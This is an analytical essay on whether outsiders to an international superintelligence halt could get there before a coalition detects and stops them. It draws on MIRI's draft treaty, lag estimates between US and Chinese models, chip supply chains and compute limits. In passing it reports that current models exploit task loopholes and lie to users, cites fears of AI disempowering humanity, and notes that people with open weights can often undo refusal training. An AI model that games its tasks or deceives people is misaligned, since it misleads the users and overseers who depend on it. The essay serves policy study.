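# Could outsiders reach superintelligence before a halt coalition can respond?

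## What does the condition say, and which halt plans rest on it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies say they aim to surpass humans across the whole range of mental work. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to prevent this by international agreement until developers know how to do it safely. Such an agreement would create a halt coalition, a group of states that have agreed to stop advancing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). It would also leave outsiders, which are states, or developers in states, that the halt does not bind. The agreement's prospects therefore depend on the condition that no outsider could reach superintelligence before the coalition's response took effect.

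### The case for a halt, and the objection that others will carry on

The case for a halt rests mainly on the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical values, called weights, that determine a modern AI model's behaviour, and nobody can read off from them what the system will try to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers are not on track to solve alignment before the first superintelligence arrives. They think AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly drive it to extinction, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing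 goals that take no account of human survival.

They have good evidence for part of this. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. Going from there to extinction is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if somebody develops AI that outperforms humans on all tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far more than societies accept from nuclear power or any other hazardous industry. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who do not worry about misaligned AI may still have reason to support one.

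Opponents reply that a halt would only change who reaches superintelligence first. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. Scher and colleagues accept much of the premise. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough figures, based on a 2025 ranking of AI models, cover only the time a follower needs to draw level with the leader. Scher and colleagues concede that it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

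They disagree with the objectors about what a coalition could do with that time. Outsiders do not defeat the halt if they need years to reach superintelligence and the coalition needs months to respond, but the objection is close to decisive if those times are reversed.

### The inequality

Written out, the condition is:

outsider's time to superintelligence > detection lag + decision time + response time

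The left-hand side is the time from when an outsider starts a dangerous project, meaning one that would end in superintelligence if nobody interfered, to when it succeeds. It has two parts. The first is catch-up time, in which an outsider that starts behind the coalition reaches the frozen frontier, the capability level where the coalition stopped. The second is the final stretch from the frozen frontier to superintelligence. Its length depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they want the halt to begin before such systems exist.

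The terms on the right describe the coalition. Detection lag is the time between the start of the project and when the coalition learns of it. It may be close to zero for a government that announces its ambitions, and years for one that hides them. Decision time runs from the first credible report to an order to act, and includes checking the report, hearing the outsider's explanation, and reaching agreement among the members. Response time runs from the order until the response has worked. An embargo on computer chips, for instance, has worked only once the outsider can no longer finish the project with the chips it already holds.

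As an invented example, suppose that an outsider needs 24 months to reach the frozen frontier and another 12 to cover the final stretch, 36 months in all. The coalition learns of the project after 10 months, takes 3 months to decide and needs 5 more to shut the project down, so it finishes in month 18, with 18 months to spare. The response window is the time within which the coalition must detect the project and act for the action to matter. Because the shutdown takes 5 months, the coalition must detect the project and reach its decision within the first 31 months.

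The condition is more demanding than the example suggests. It has to hold for the fastest outsider on every day of the halt, because a coalition that would easily beat most would-be builders gains little if it loses to one. The coalition also has to act without knowing the left-hand side, since nobody has measured the distance to superintelligence. Its members would be working from an estimate, and those who feared the distance was short would want to move early, on thin evidence, against a state that might not be trying to build superintelligence.

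The inequality also applies to a coalition member that cheats. The main difference is that a cheating member may already be at the frozen frontier and need no time to catch up, although it would have to work under inspection.

### Stopping the outsider and resuming one's own programme

The response time depends on what the coalition chooses to do. It can stop the outsider by persuasion, pressure, sabotage or force, or it can resume its own AI programme and try to reach superintelligence first. These responses take different amounts of time, but people who say that a coalition "could always respond" tend not to distinguish between them.

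Stopping works if the coalition shuts the project down at any point before it succeeds, so the whole of the outsider's time is available, catch-up and final stretch alike. Resuming is a race. After detecting the project and deciding, the coalition needs some time to restart (reassembling teams, returning data centres to training) and must then cover the final stretch itself:

detection lag + decision time + restart time + coalition's final stretch < catch-up time + outsider's final stretch

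If both sides cover the final stretch at the same speed, it cancels out, and what remains is:

detection lag + decision time + restart time < catch-up time

So a coalition that means to resume has to find the outsider, decide and restart before the outsider catches up with the frozen frontier. In the example, with a restart time of 4 months, this takes 17 months against a catch-up time of 24, leaving a margin of 7. If the outsider hides its work for 20 months instead of 10, stopping still succeeds, in month 28 of 36, but resuming fails because the coalition would restart in month 27, three months after the outsider had caught up.

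The assumption of equal speed could be wrong in either direction. A coalition that kept most of the world's AI chips would probably finish the remaining work to superintelligence faster than an outsider with few chips, and so regain some of the lost margin. It would lose more of the margin if it had let its research teams disperse or had destroyed its chips.

Resuming is attractive mainly because it requires no power over the outsider. A government can order its own laboratories back to work even when it cannot bomb, bribe or embargo a rival. How good the outcome would be depends on why one wanted the halt. Someone who mainly fears a hostile state having superintelligence would see getting there first as a tolerable second best. But someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence would expect the coalition's to be no safer than the outsider's, and its builders to have had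 less time to be careful.

Scher and colleagues hold the latter view, but they name two threats to their agreement, countries that stay outside it and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. They admit that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds ASI against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves. Leaders who expect to face that choice will want to keep the means of resuming quickly, but the chips, models and experts that allow a quick restart would also shorten the time a cheating member needed.

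### How three plans rely on the condition

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. The US and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that governs by unanimous consensus, and a technical body under the Council would track chips and verify how members use them. Members would cap the size of training runs, gather their AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until the dangers had receded, which could take decades.

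Many of the provisions affect a term of the inequality. Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment lengthen an outsider's route to superintelligence. Whistleblower channels and the intelligence services of the two leading powers shorten the detection lag. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, a signatory would have five days to respond to an inquiry, which limits decision time in disputes between members. The articles also authorise protective measures in advance, from sanctions up to force in extreme cases, against anyone when credible evidence shows they are attempting ASI. A member leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the coalition could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue ASI. That state would start at or near the frozen frontier and need little or no time to catch up, and the notice period compensates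 for this.

The plan is weaker against outsiders. Inspectors can go only where a signatory lets them in, and the draft requires signatories only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-signatories. MIRI's team deals with this mainly by expecting few outsiders. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition including the US and China could attract nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those inducements fail. The condition depends on this political forecast, because the detection lag would probably be longest in a country that had chips and admitted no inspectors. The need for unanimity might also delay a response if the outsider were a friend of one of the two powers on the Council.

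The same authors address the condition when they discuss breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a state that abandons its commitments would need to get a weapon. Their draft lets existing AI chips keep running under supervision because people benefit from the AI services those chips provide. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to build ASI quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If states instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They are "optimistic" that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Keeping the chips therefore shortens the time a violator would need, and the plan relies on the coalition being able to respond quickly.

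The proposal on the ASI Prevention website starts instead with an agreement among middle powers, states with economic and diplomatic weight but without frontier AI industries to match those of the US and China. It would take force once its members accounted for 20% of world GDP and population. The US and China together produce less than half of the world's output, so the agreement could begin without either of them. If it did, the two most likely builders of superintelligence would be outsiders from the first day. They would already be at the frontier and would only need to make the remaining progress from there to superintelligence.

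This makes response time the critical term. Detection would be comparatively easy at first, since American and Chinese companies advertise their progress, although they need not advertise all of it. Members with no leading programme could hardly respond by resuming development, so the plan depends on stopping the strongest states in the world. To meet the condition, the coalition would have to recruit widely enough, and press hard enough, for Washington and Beijing to give way before their developers reached superintelligence.

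*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, describes a US-China deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. Under this plan, the condition has to hold for a stated period. An outsider that could not finish before, say, 2043 would be no great threat to the five-year pause, because the coalition would have resumed development three years earlier. The coalition could also use the six years between the deal and the pause to locate chips and build up inspection before the pause depended on them.

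On the other hand, a pause in 2035 probably freezes the frontier at a much higher level than a halt today would. If AI has kept improving until then, the remaining distance to superintelligence will be shorter, and an outsider that caught up by copying or stealing the coalition's models could be close to reaching it. Because the restart is planned, resuming is also a more natural response to an outsider's project than it is for MIRI. Members would presumably keep their programmes ready to restart, and if an outsider's project came to light in 2039, they would have to decide whether to bring the date forward by a year.

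### Where things stand in December 2026

None of these agreements exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for theirs did not yet exist, and the US and China have since taken much more modest steps. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

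The name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" can mislead, because "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, compares the two official texts and shows that the White House used this name where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue". The talks concern the risks and benefits of AI as a whole, and the governments did not announce a halt to ASI in the sense of the three plans.

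The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in early November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese readout promised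 greater cooperation on AI in general terms. Officials scheduled a further round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen understanding limits how capable an AI system either country may build. The incident channel resembles an early piece of the path that MIRI sketches towards its own agreement, in which the two powers first track AI hardware at home and later open secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. A working channel could shorten decision time in a crisis by letting one government question the other directly. It would do little to shorten detection lag, since each side would share only what it chose to. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*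 that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Meanwhile, both governments are competing over AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump told reporters afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins," but also said he was open to moderate safety rules worked out with Xi (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Gao Wen, who directs China's Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears of losing control were no reason to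 slow development. He would restrict only systems that might escape their design limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that draws on the South China Morning Post.

A halt has some support in the US Congress. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027. The administration opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is import duties and the future of the tariff truce.

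## Who would be outside the coalition, and how far behind are they?

A halt coalition has to be able to respond before the fastest outsider reaches superintelligence, and its membership determines who that outsider is. If only the United States stops, the fastest outsider is China, which is months behind. If both stop, it is some third country with far fewer chips. If a group of middle powers stops without either of them, the fastest outsiders are already in the lead. The same rules and inspectors could therefore be enough for one coalition but not for another.

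### If the United States halts alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the lag in this case would be about six months, and most measurements since then have been close to that. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the current lag at six and a half months.

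In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated a newer model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

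Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, briefly seemed to overturn these figures. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. In one widely used ranking, K3 trailed only the two newest American models. UK AISI and CAISI then tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to write an exploit, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These tests cover only hacking, and K3 may be closer in other areas, but they give reason to doubt that the gap had closed.

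The lag could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, citing export controls, China's immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

### What these lags measure

This kind of lag is the number of months between the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower and the follower's own release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lag this way.

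Companies release models in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. On Epoch AI's index, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. That is just below the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, so the rule gives a lag of eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.60, which is above GPT-5, so its first match is Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November and the lag is five months. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, and the margin of error on each is several times that. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

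An outsider's lag in months is also different from its gap in capability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The leaders had sped up, so four months of their recent progress equaled more than eight months of their earlier progress. An outsider advancing at the earlier pace would need about eight and a half months to gain the same 8 points.

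Some comparisons can't be converted into a time lag. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the leading American model had 1,503 points in March and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. A 39-point lead is usually read to mean that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale has no natural zero, and a model can please users in everyday conversation while being much weaker at research.

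The measured gap also depends on the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models from 2026, on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although the two were almost level on school mathematics problems that nearly every recent model can solve. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks more broadly and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and easy tests can't show how far ahead the leading model is.

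All these figures compare models that companies have released. A halt would freeze the frontier at whatever systems the laboratories had, released or not, so outsiders could be further behind than the figures show. UK AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What happens to the lag when the leader stops

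China's lag is shorter partly because it can follow the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), Chinese companies distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. They also benefit from espionage and from researchers reading each other's blogs. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. This is consistent with the Institute for Progress's calculation, summarised by Heffernan, that the American advantage in training compute alone would imply a lead of about 13 months.

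ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. A leader that halts would eventually lose its lead, but how much its followers can copy still affects how soon that happens. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from American models already on sale until they reached the frozen frontier, so they could plausibly catch up in roughly half a year. The last part would take longer if American companies locked away their unreleased models. Beyond the frozen frontier, Chinese laboratories would have no leader to learn from.

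Whichever figure is right, a halt by the United States alone would gain little time. The American government would have about a year to detect, decide and respond to a nuclear-armed state that was racing openly.

### If the United States and China halt together

In this case, Scher and colleagues estimated that the next developer would take "a couple of years" to catch up. The evidence on that developer is weaker than on China. France has Mistral AI, which released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. Epoch AI scored it at 134.88, close to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would put it under seven months behind. But the margin of error runs from 124.93 to 136.49, which includes the score of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, so the lag could be 26 months. One score from 2025 is also poor evidence about the end of 2026. In July 2026, Counterpoint Research judged in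 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* that no Western open model, including American ones, matched K3 or GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI's US–China comparison lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so if Britain did not join a halt, part of a leading laboratory would be on an outsider's territory. The chips and the parent company would remain under American law, but the staff could look for other employers. MIRI worries about researchers moving to outsiders in general, because few people can advance the frontier and a handful of them could transform a weak programme. Its draft would therefore make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. A member could also cheat by moving its own project to a country without inspectors, so even an outsider with no ambitions of its own might host a dangerous project.

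Open weights narrow the gap for all of them. Even a country with no AI industry can download a model a few months behind the frontier. According to UK AISI, developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. Running such a model takes relatively little hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Scher and colleagues say that frontier development takes thousands of chips.

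Open weights would give an outsider a capable assistant for its programmers and researchers, a base for further training, and a source of training data. They would not give it the original training data or the experience of the people who built the model. An outsider could therefore use a near-frontier model much sooner than it could develop one, and "a couple of years" may still be a fair estimate of its lag as a developer. Every outsider would start from the best model openly released before the halt, so a coalition that expected to halt would gain by ending open releases well beforehand.

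### Who has the chips

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. The gap in spending is smaller. Goldman Sachs, as cited by Heffernan, expected the largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to one.

Below these two, the ranking depends on whether one counts data centres by location, owner or customer, since each may be in a different country. The Commerce Department wrote its new rules on rented chips because Chinese firms use American hardware abroad. Heffernan mentions accusations, which China's embassy called entirely unfounded, that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. For a halt, location probably matters most, because a government outside the coalition could seize the chips on its soil, whoever owned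 them. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement between China and the NATO states, which leaves outsiders with much less but not negligible capability. It imagines one outsider acquiring enough chips for the largest training run the agreement allows. The outsider would still need a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build at the scale of a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, is expected to take 12. Finke treats four months as the warning signatories could count on, and recommends it as the notice period for leaving the agreement. The scenario assumes the outsider has already found a seller, which is the step a coalition has the best chance of preventing.

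### How a coalition could deny chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies that would be hard to replace. According to MIRI, American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. To print the smallest circuit features, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind stacked close to the processor, from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States.

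An outsider that lost access would have to reproduce every one of these steps, since a chip design is useless without a factory and a factory is useless without the machines. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. The allies are necessary because the United States and China don't control TSMC, ASML or the Korean memory makers by themselves, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to join or at least enforce the export rules. Taiwan would be an awkward partner in a coalition that Beijing helps to lead, since Beijing claims the island.

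Export controls do not remove the chips that outsiders already own. MIRI expects these stocks to shrink because chips break down with use and become obsolete. But breakdown is slow. If one chip in ten failed every year, an outsider would still have more than half its stock after six years. Obsolescence protects even less during a halt, because an old chip is obsolete only compared with newer ones. It does as many calculations as before, and improving algorithms would let it do more with them. Shrinking stocks therefore help a halt that lasts decades much more than they help in its first few years, when outsiders hold the most chips.

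Chip denial is weakest if China stays outside. China is already trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow because modern chips are so complex. Heffernan finds China catching up quickly in models and electricity supply but more slowly in leading-edge chips. On some estimates, its largest technology companies were increasing their investment by more than 80% a year, against about 76% for the American ones, so the ratio is barely changing. The controls therefore seem to limit China without stopping it, and it has stayed about half a year behind with a sixteenth of the computing power. Denial might hold for decades against a smaller country, but it would delay China by some years, and a long halt would give Chinese industry time to fill the gaps.

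### If middle powers halt without either

In the middle-power plan, the outsiders only have to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, and they started working on that before the coalition existed. The coalition begins with no way to shut their projects down. Until it finds one, its response time has no upper limit, so the condition fails even if superintelligence is decades away.

Building its own leading programme is not a realistic alternative for a middle power. Forethought, a research organisation that has proposed a strategy for middle powers, advises them against trying because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

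The remaining option is deterrence. The plan sets out in advance which kinds of AI research its members would treat as crossing a line, and ties each to a penalty that all of them would impose together, up to complete economic isolation. The coalition could then be slower than the leading developers, as long as Washington and Beijing concluded early enough that they would lose more by continuing than they could gain. The question becomes whether an outsider would choose to try, rather than whether it could finish in time.

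Middle powers have leverage, since ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers are all in the territory of possible members. Cutting off these supplies would hurt both superpowers, but it would also leave the United States with the largest stock of AI chips in the world. The possible members with this leverage are also among those that rely most on American military protection, so they might prefer to trade it for something else. Forethought suggests that middle powers use the same supplies to secure access to American AI, by threatening to supply China instead. A government that took that advice would be supporting the race in return for a share of the results.

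Deterrence also weakens as superintelligence gets closer. A superpower might accept a year of total isolation if it believed that superintelligence was a year away and would bring it lasting dominance. The plan acknowledges this and calls for the coalition to be in place before AI research is automated, while diplomatic and economic pressure might still be enough. The hope is that growing membership would eventually lead one superpower to join in order to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to follow. If that happened, the outsiders would again be countries that had to catch up.

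## How much compute would an outsider need?

Keeping chips from outsiders protects a halt only if superintelligence takes more computing than they can gather, and nobody knows how much it takes. Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of additions, multiplications and similar operations the computers perform. A run of 1e24 FLOP has a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 1e25 is ten times as much. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 1e15 operations a second. Chips are idle part of the time, so a reasonable assumption is that they average half that speed.

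Estimates based on the human brain suggest that 1e23 FLOP might be enough to train a human-level system, and 16 such chips could do that in five months. Estimates based on current AI are much higher for superintelligence, perhaps 1e28 FLOP or more, which would occupy over 600,000 chips for a year. Superintelligence would be within reach of almost any country at the first figure but only a few at the second.

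### Extrapolating from current training runs

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5e26 FLOP. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so larger runs may exist. No known run has produced a superintelligence, which suggests that today's methods need more compute or something besides compute.

The requirement could be high because most progress so far has come from using more compute. Scher and colleagues write that this has been the main source of recent advances, and that more capable models have needed larger runs. If that continues, superintelligence will need larger runs than today's. A requirement of 1e28 FLOP, 20 times the largest published run, would not be an extreme guess.

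Any estimate extrapolated from past training runs is a guess, because nobody knows where on the trend line superintelligence would fall. Developers can predict roughly how ten times the compute will change a model's scores on some tests, but no one knows which scores would mean that a system surpasses humans at everything. The size of past runs also reflects what companies could afford, not necessarily what the task required. The requirement falls over time, too, as better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Some researchers doubt that today's kind of AI would reach superintelligence at any size. If they are right, extrapolating from it gives no estimate at all.

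### Anchors from the human brain

The brain is the only system known to have reached human-level intelligence, and researchers can roughly estimate how much computation it does. It has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. In a report on the brain's computing power, the researcher Joe Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which would put the brain at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

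A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so if the brain runs at 1e14 FLOP per second, learning everything that person knows took about 1e23 FLOP. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay on whether AI could improve explosively, puts the total at 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. The largest published AI training run used 50 times the top of that range. If compute were all that mattered, the leading companies would have passed human level some time ago.

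The essay suggests that an AI run can match the brain's arithmetic and still fall far short of the brain's memory traffic. Graphics chips fetch numbers from memory 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than they calculate, while the brain moves about as much data as it processes. On this view, human-level AI needs roughly the compute of GPT-4, and superintelligence needs far more.

Another objection is that a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Counting evolution's search as part of the training would raise the total by many orders of magnitude. How much of it should count depends on how much evolution built in. If the brain is mostly a general learning method with a few settings, programmers could find the settings by trial and error, but if it contains a lot of fine-tuned machinery, they would have to reproduce that machinery or use compute to search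 for it.

### Could a different kind of AI need far less?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 1e14 FLOP per second would be more than enough to run a human-level system. He thought it 75% likely that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could do so at human speed. The median estimate on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was 3e17 FLOP per second, 3,000 times his figure.

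Much of the difference comes from how one would copy the brain. Byrnes would work out the brain's learning method and write it directly as software, without simulating nerve cells. He compares this to multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop, which is vastly faster than using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He thinks the direct approach could reduce the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number. One commenter on the *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* post accepted his count of signals but objected that they are highly sparse, with only a few connections active at any moment, and that graphics chips run such circuits very differently from a brain.

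In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the argument to training, guessing that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that a small genome can specify. Humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Byrnes believes that language models lack this core ability and that developers make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and labour.

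Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where large profits are at stake, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method remains undiscovered. But he points to exceptions, such as the long delay before anyone put wheels on suitcases. He also notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex works. This suggests that something important remains undiscovered, as he argues, but also that outsiders would struggle to discover it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly argues that even a simple core of intelligence might take a long time to turn into working algorithms.

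The claim about training has the weakest support. Byrnes observed in 2023 that the ratio of training compute to running compute comes out about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and he had no great explanation for this. He also doesn't argue for his view that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

If he is right, chip controls are nearly irrelevant. He expects that tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and he thinks governments would gain little from knowing where every giant data centre is. How soon an outsider could succeed would then depend on when somebody found the method, and that person could as easily be a student in a member state as an outsider. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not survive if another approach succeeded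 with far fewer resources, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run above 1e24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 1e23 FLOP. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

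Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Nobody knows which scale is dangerous either, so they set the limit low. Existing models such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3e24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5e24) already exceed it. The limit is below any plausibly dangerous scale to leave room for improvements in algorithms.

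The lower limit for existing models was chosen because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP and had released many of them openly. No agreement could recall the released models, but one could stop people from developing them much further. The 1e22 FLOP limit is set at a scale where models have so far seemed harmless. By supervising runs just above it, the coalition would see whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban.

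The hardware limit is meant to slow down anyone who breaks the training limits. Sixteen H100s, the most the limit allows, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed it. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are harder to find. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study. It also notes that 16 chips is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

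The protection the limits give can be estimated from chip counts. If each chip can perform 1e15 FLOP per second and runs at 50% use, 16 chips perform 8e15 FLOP per second and 10,000 chips perform 5e18.

| Limit on a run | What happens above it | Time for 16 chips | Time for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | approval and monitoring | 14 days | 33 minutes |
| 1e23 FLOP | ban on further training of existing models | 5 months | under 6 hours |
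| 1e24 FLOP | ban on all training | 4 years | 2.3 days |

Scher and colleagues get half these times for 16 chips, about a week for 1e22 and two years for 1e24, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers and so do twice as many operations a second. Either way, a small hidden cluster is poorly suited to training a large model from scratch but much better suited to developing an existing one, since it reaches the 1e23 limit in ten weeks to five months.

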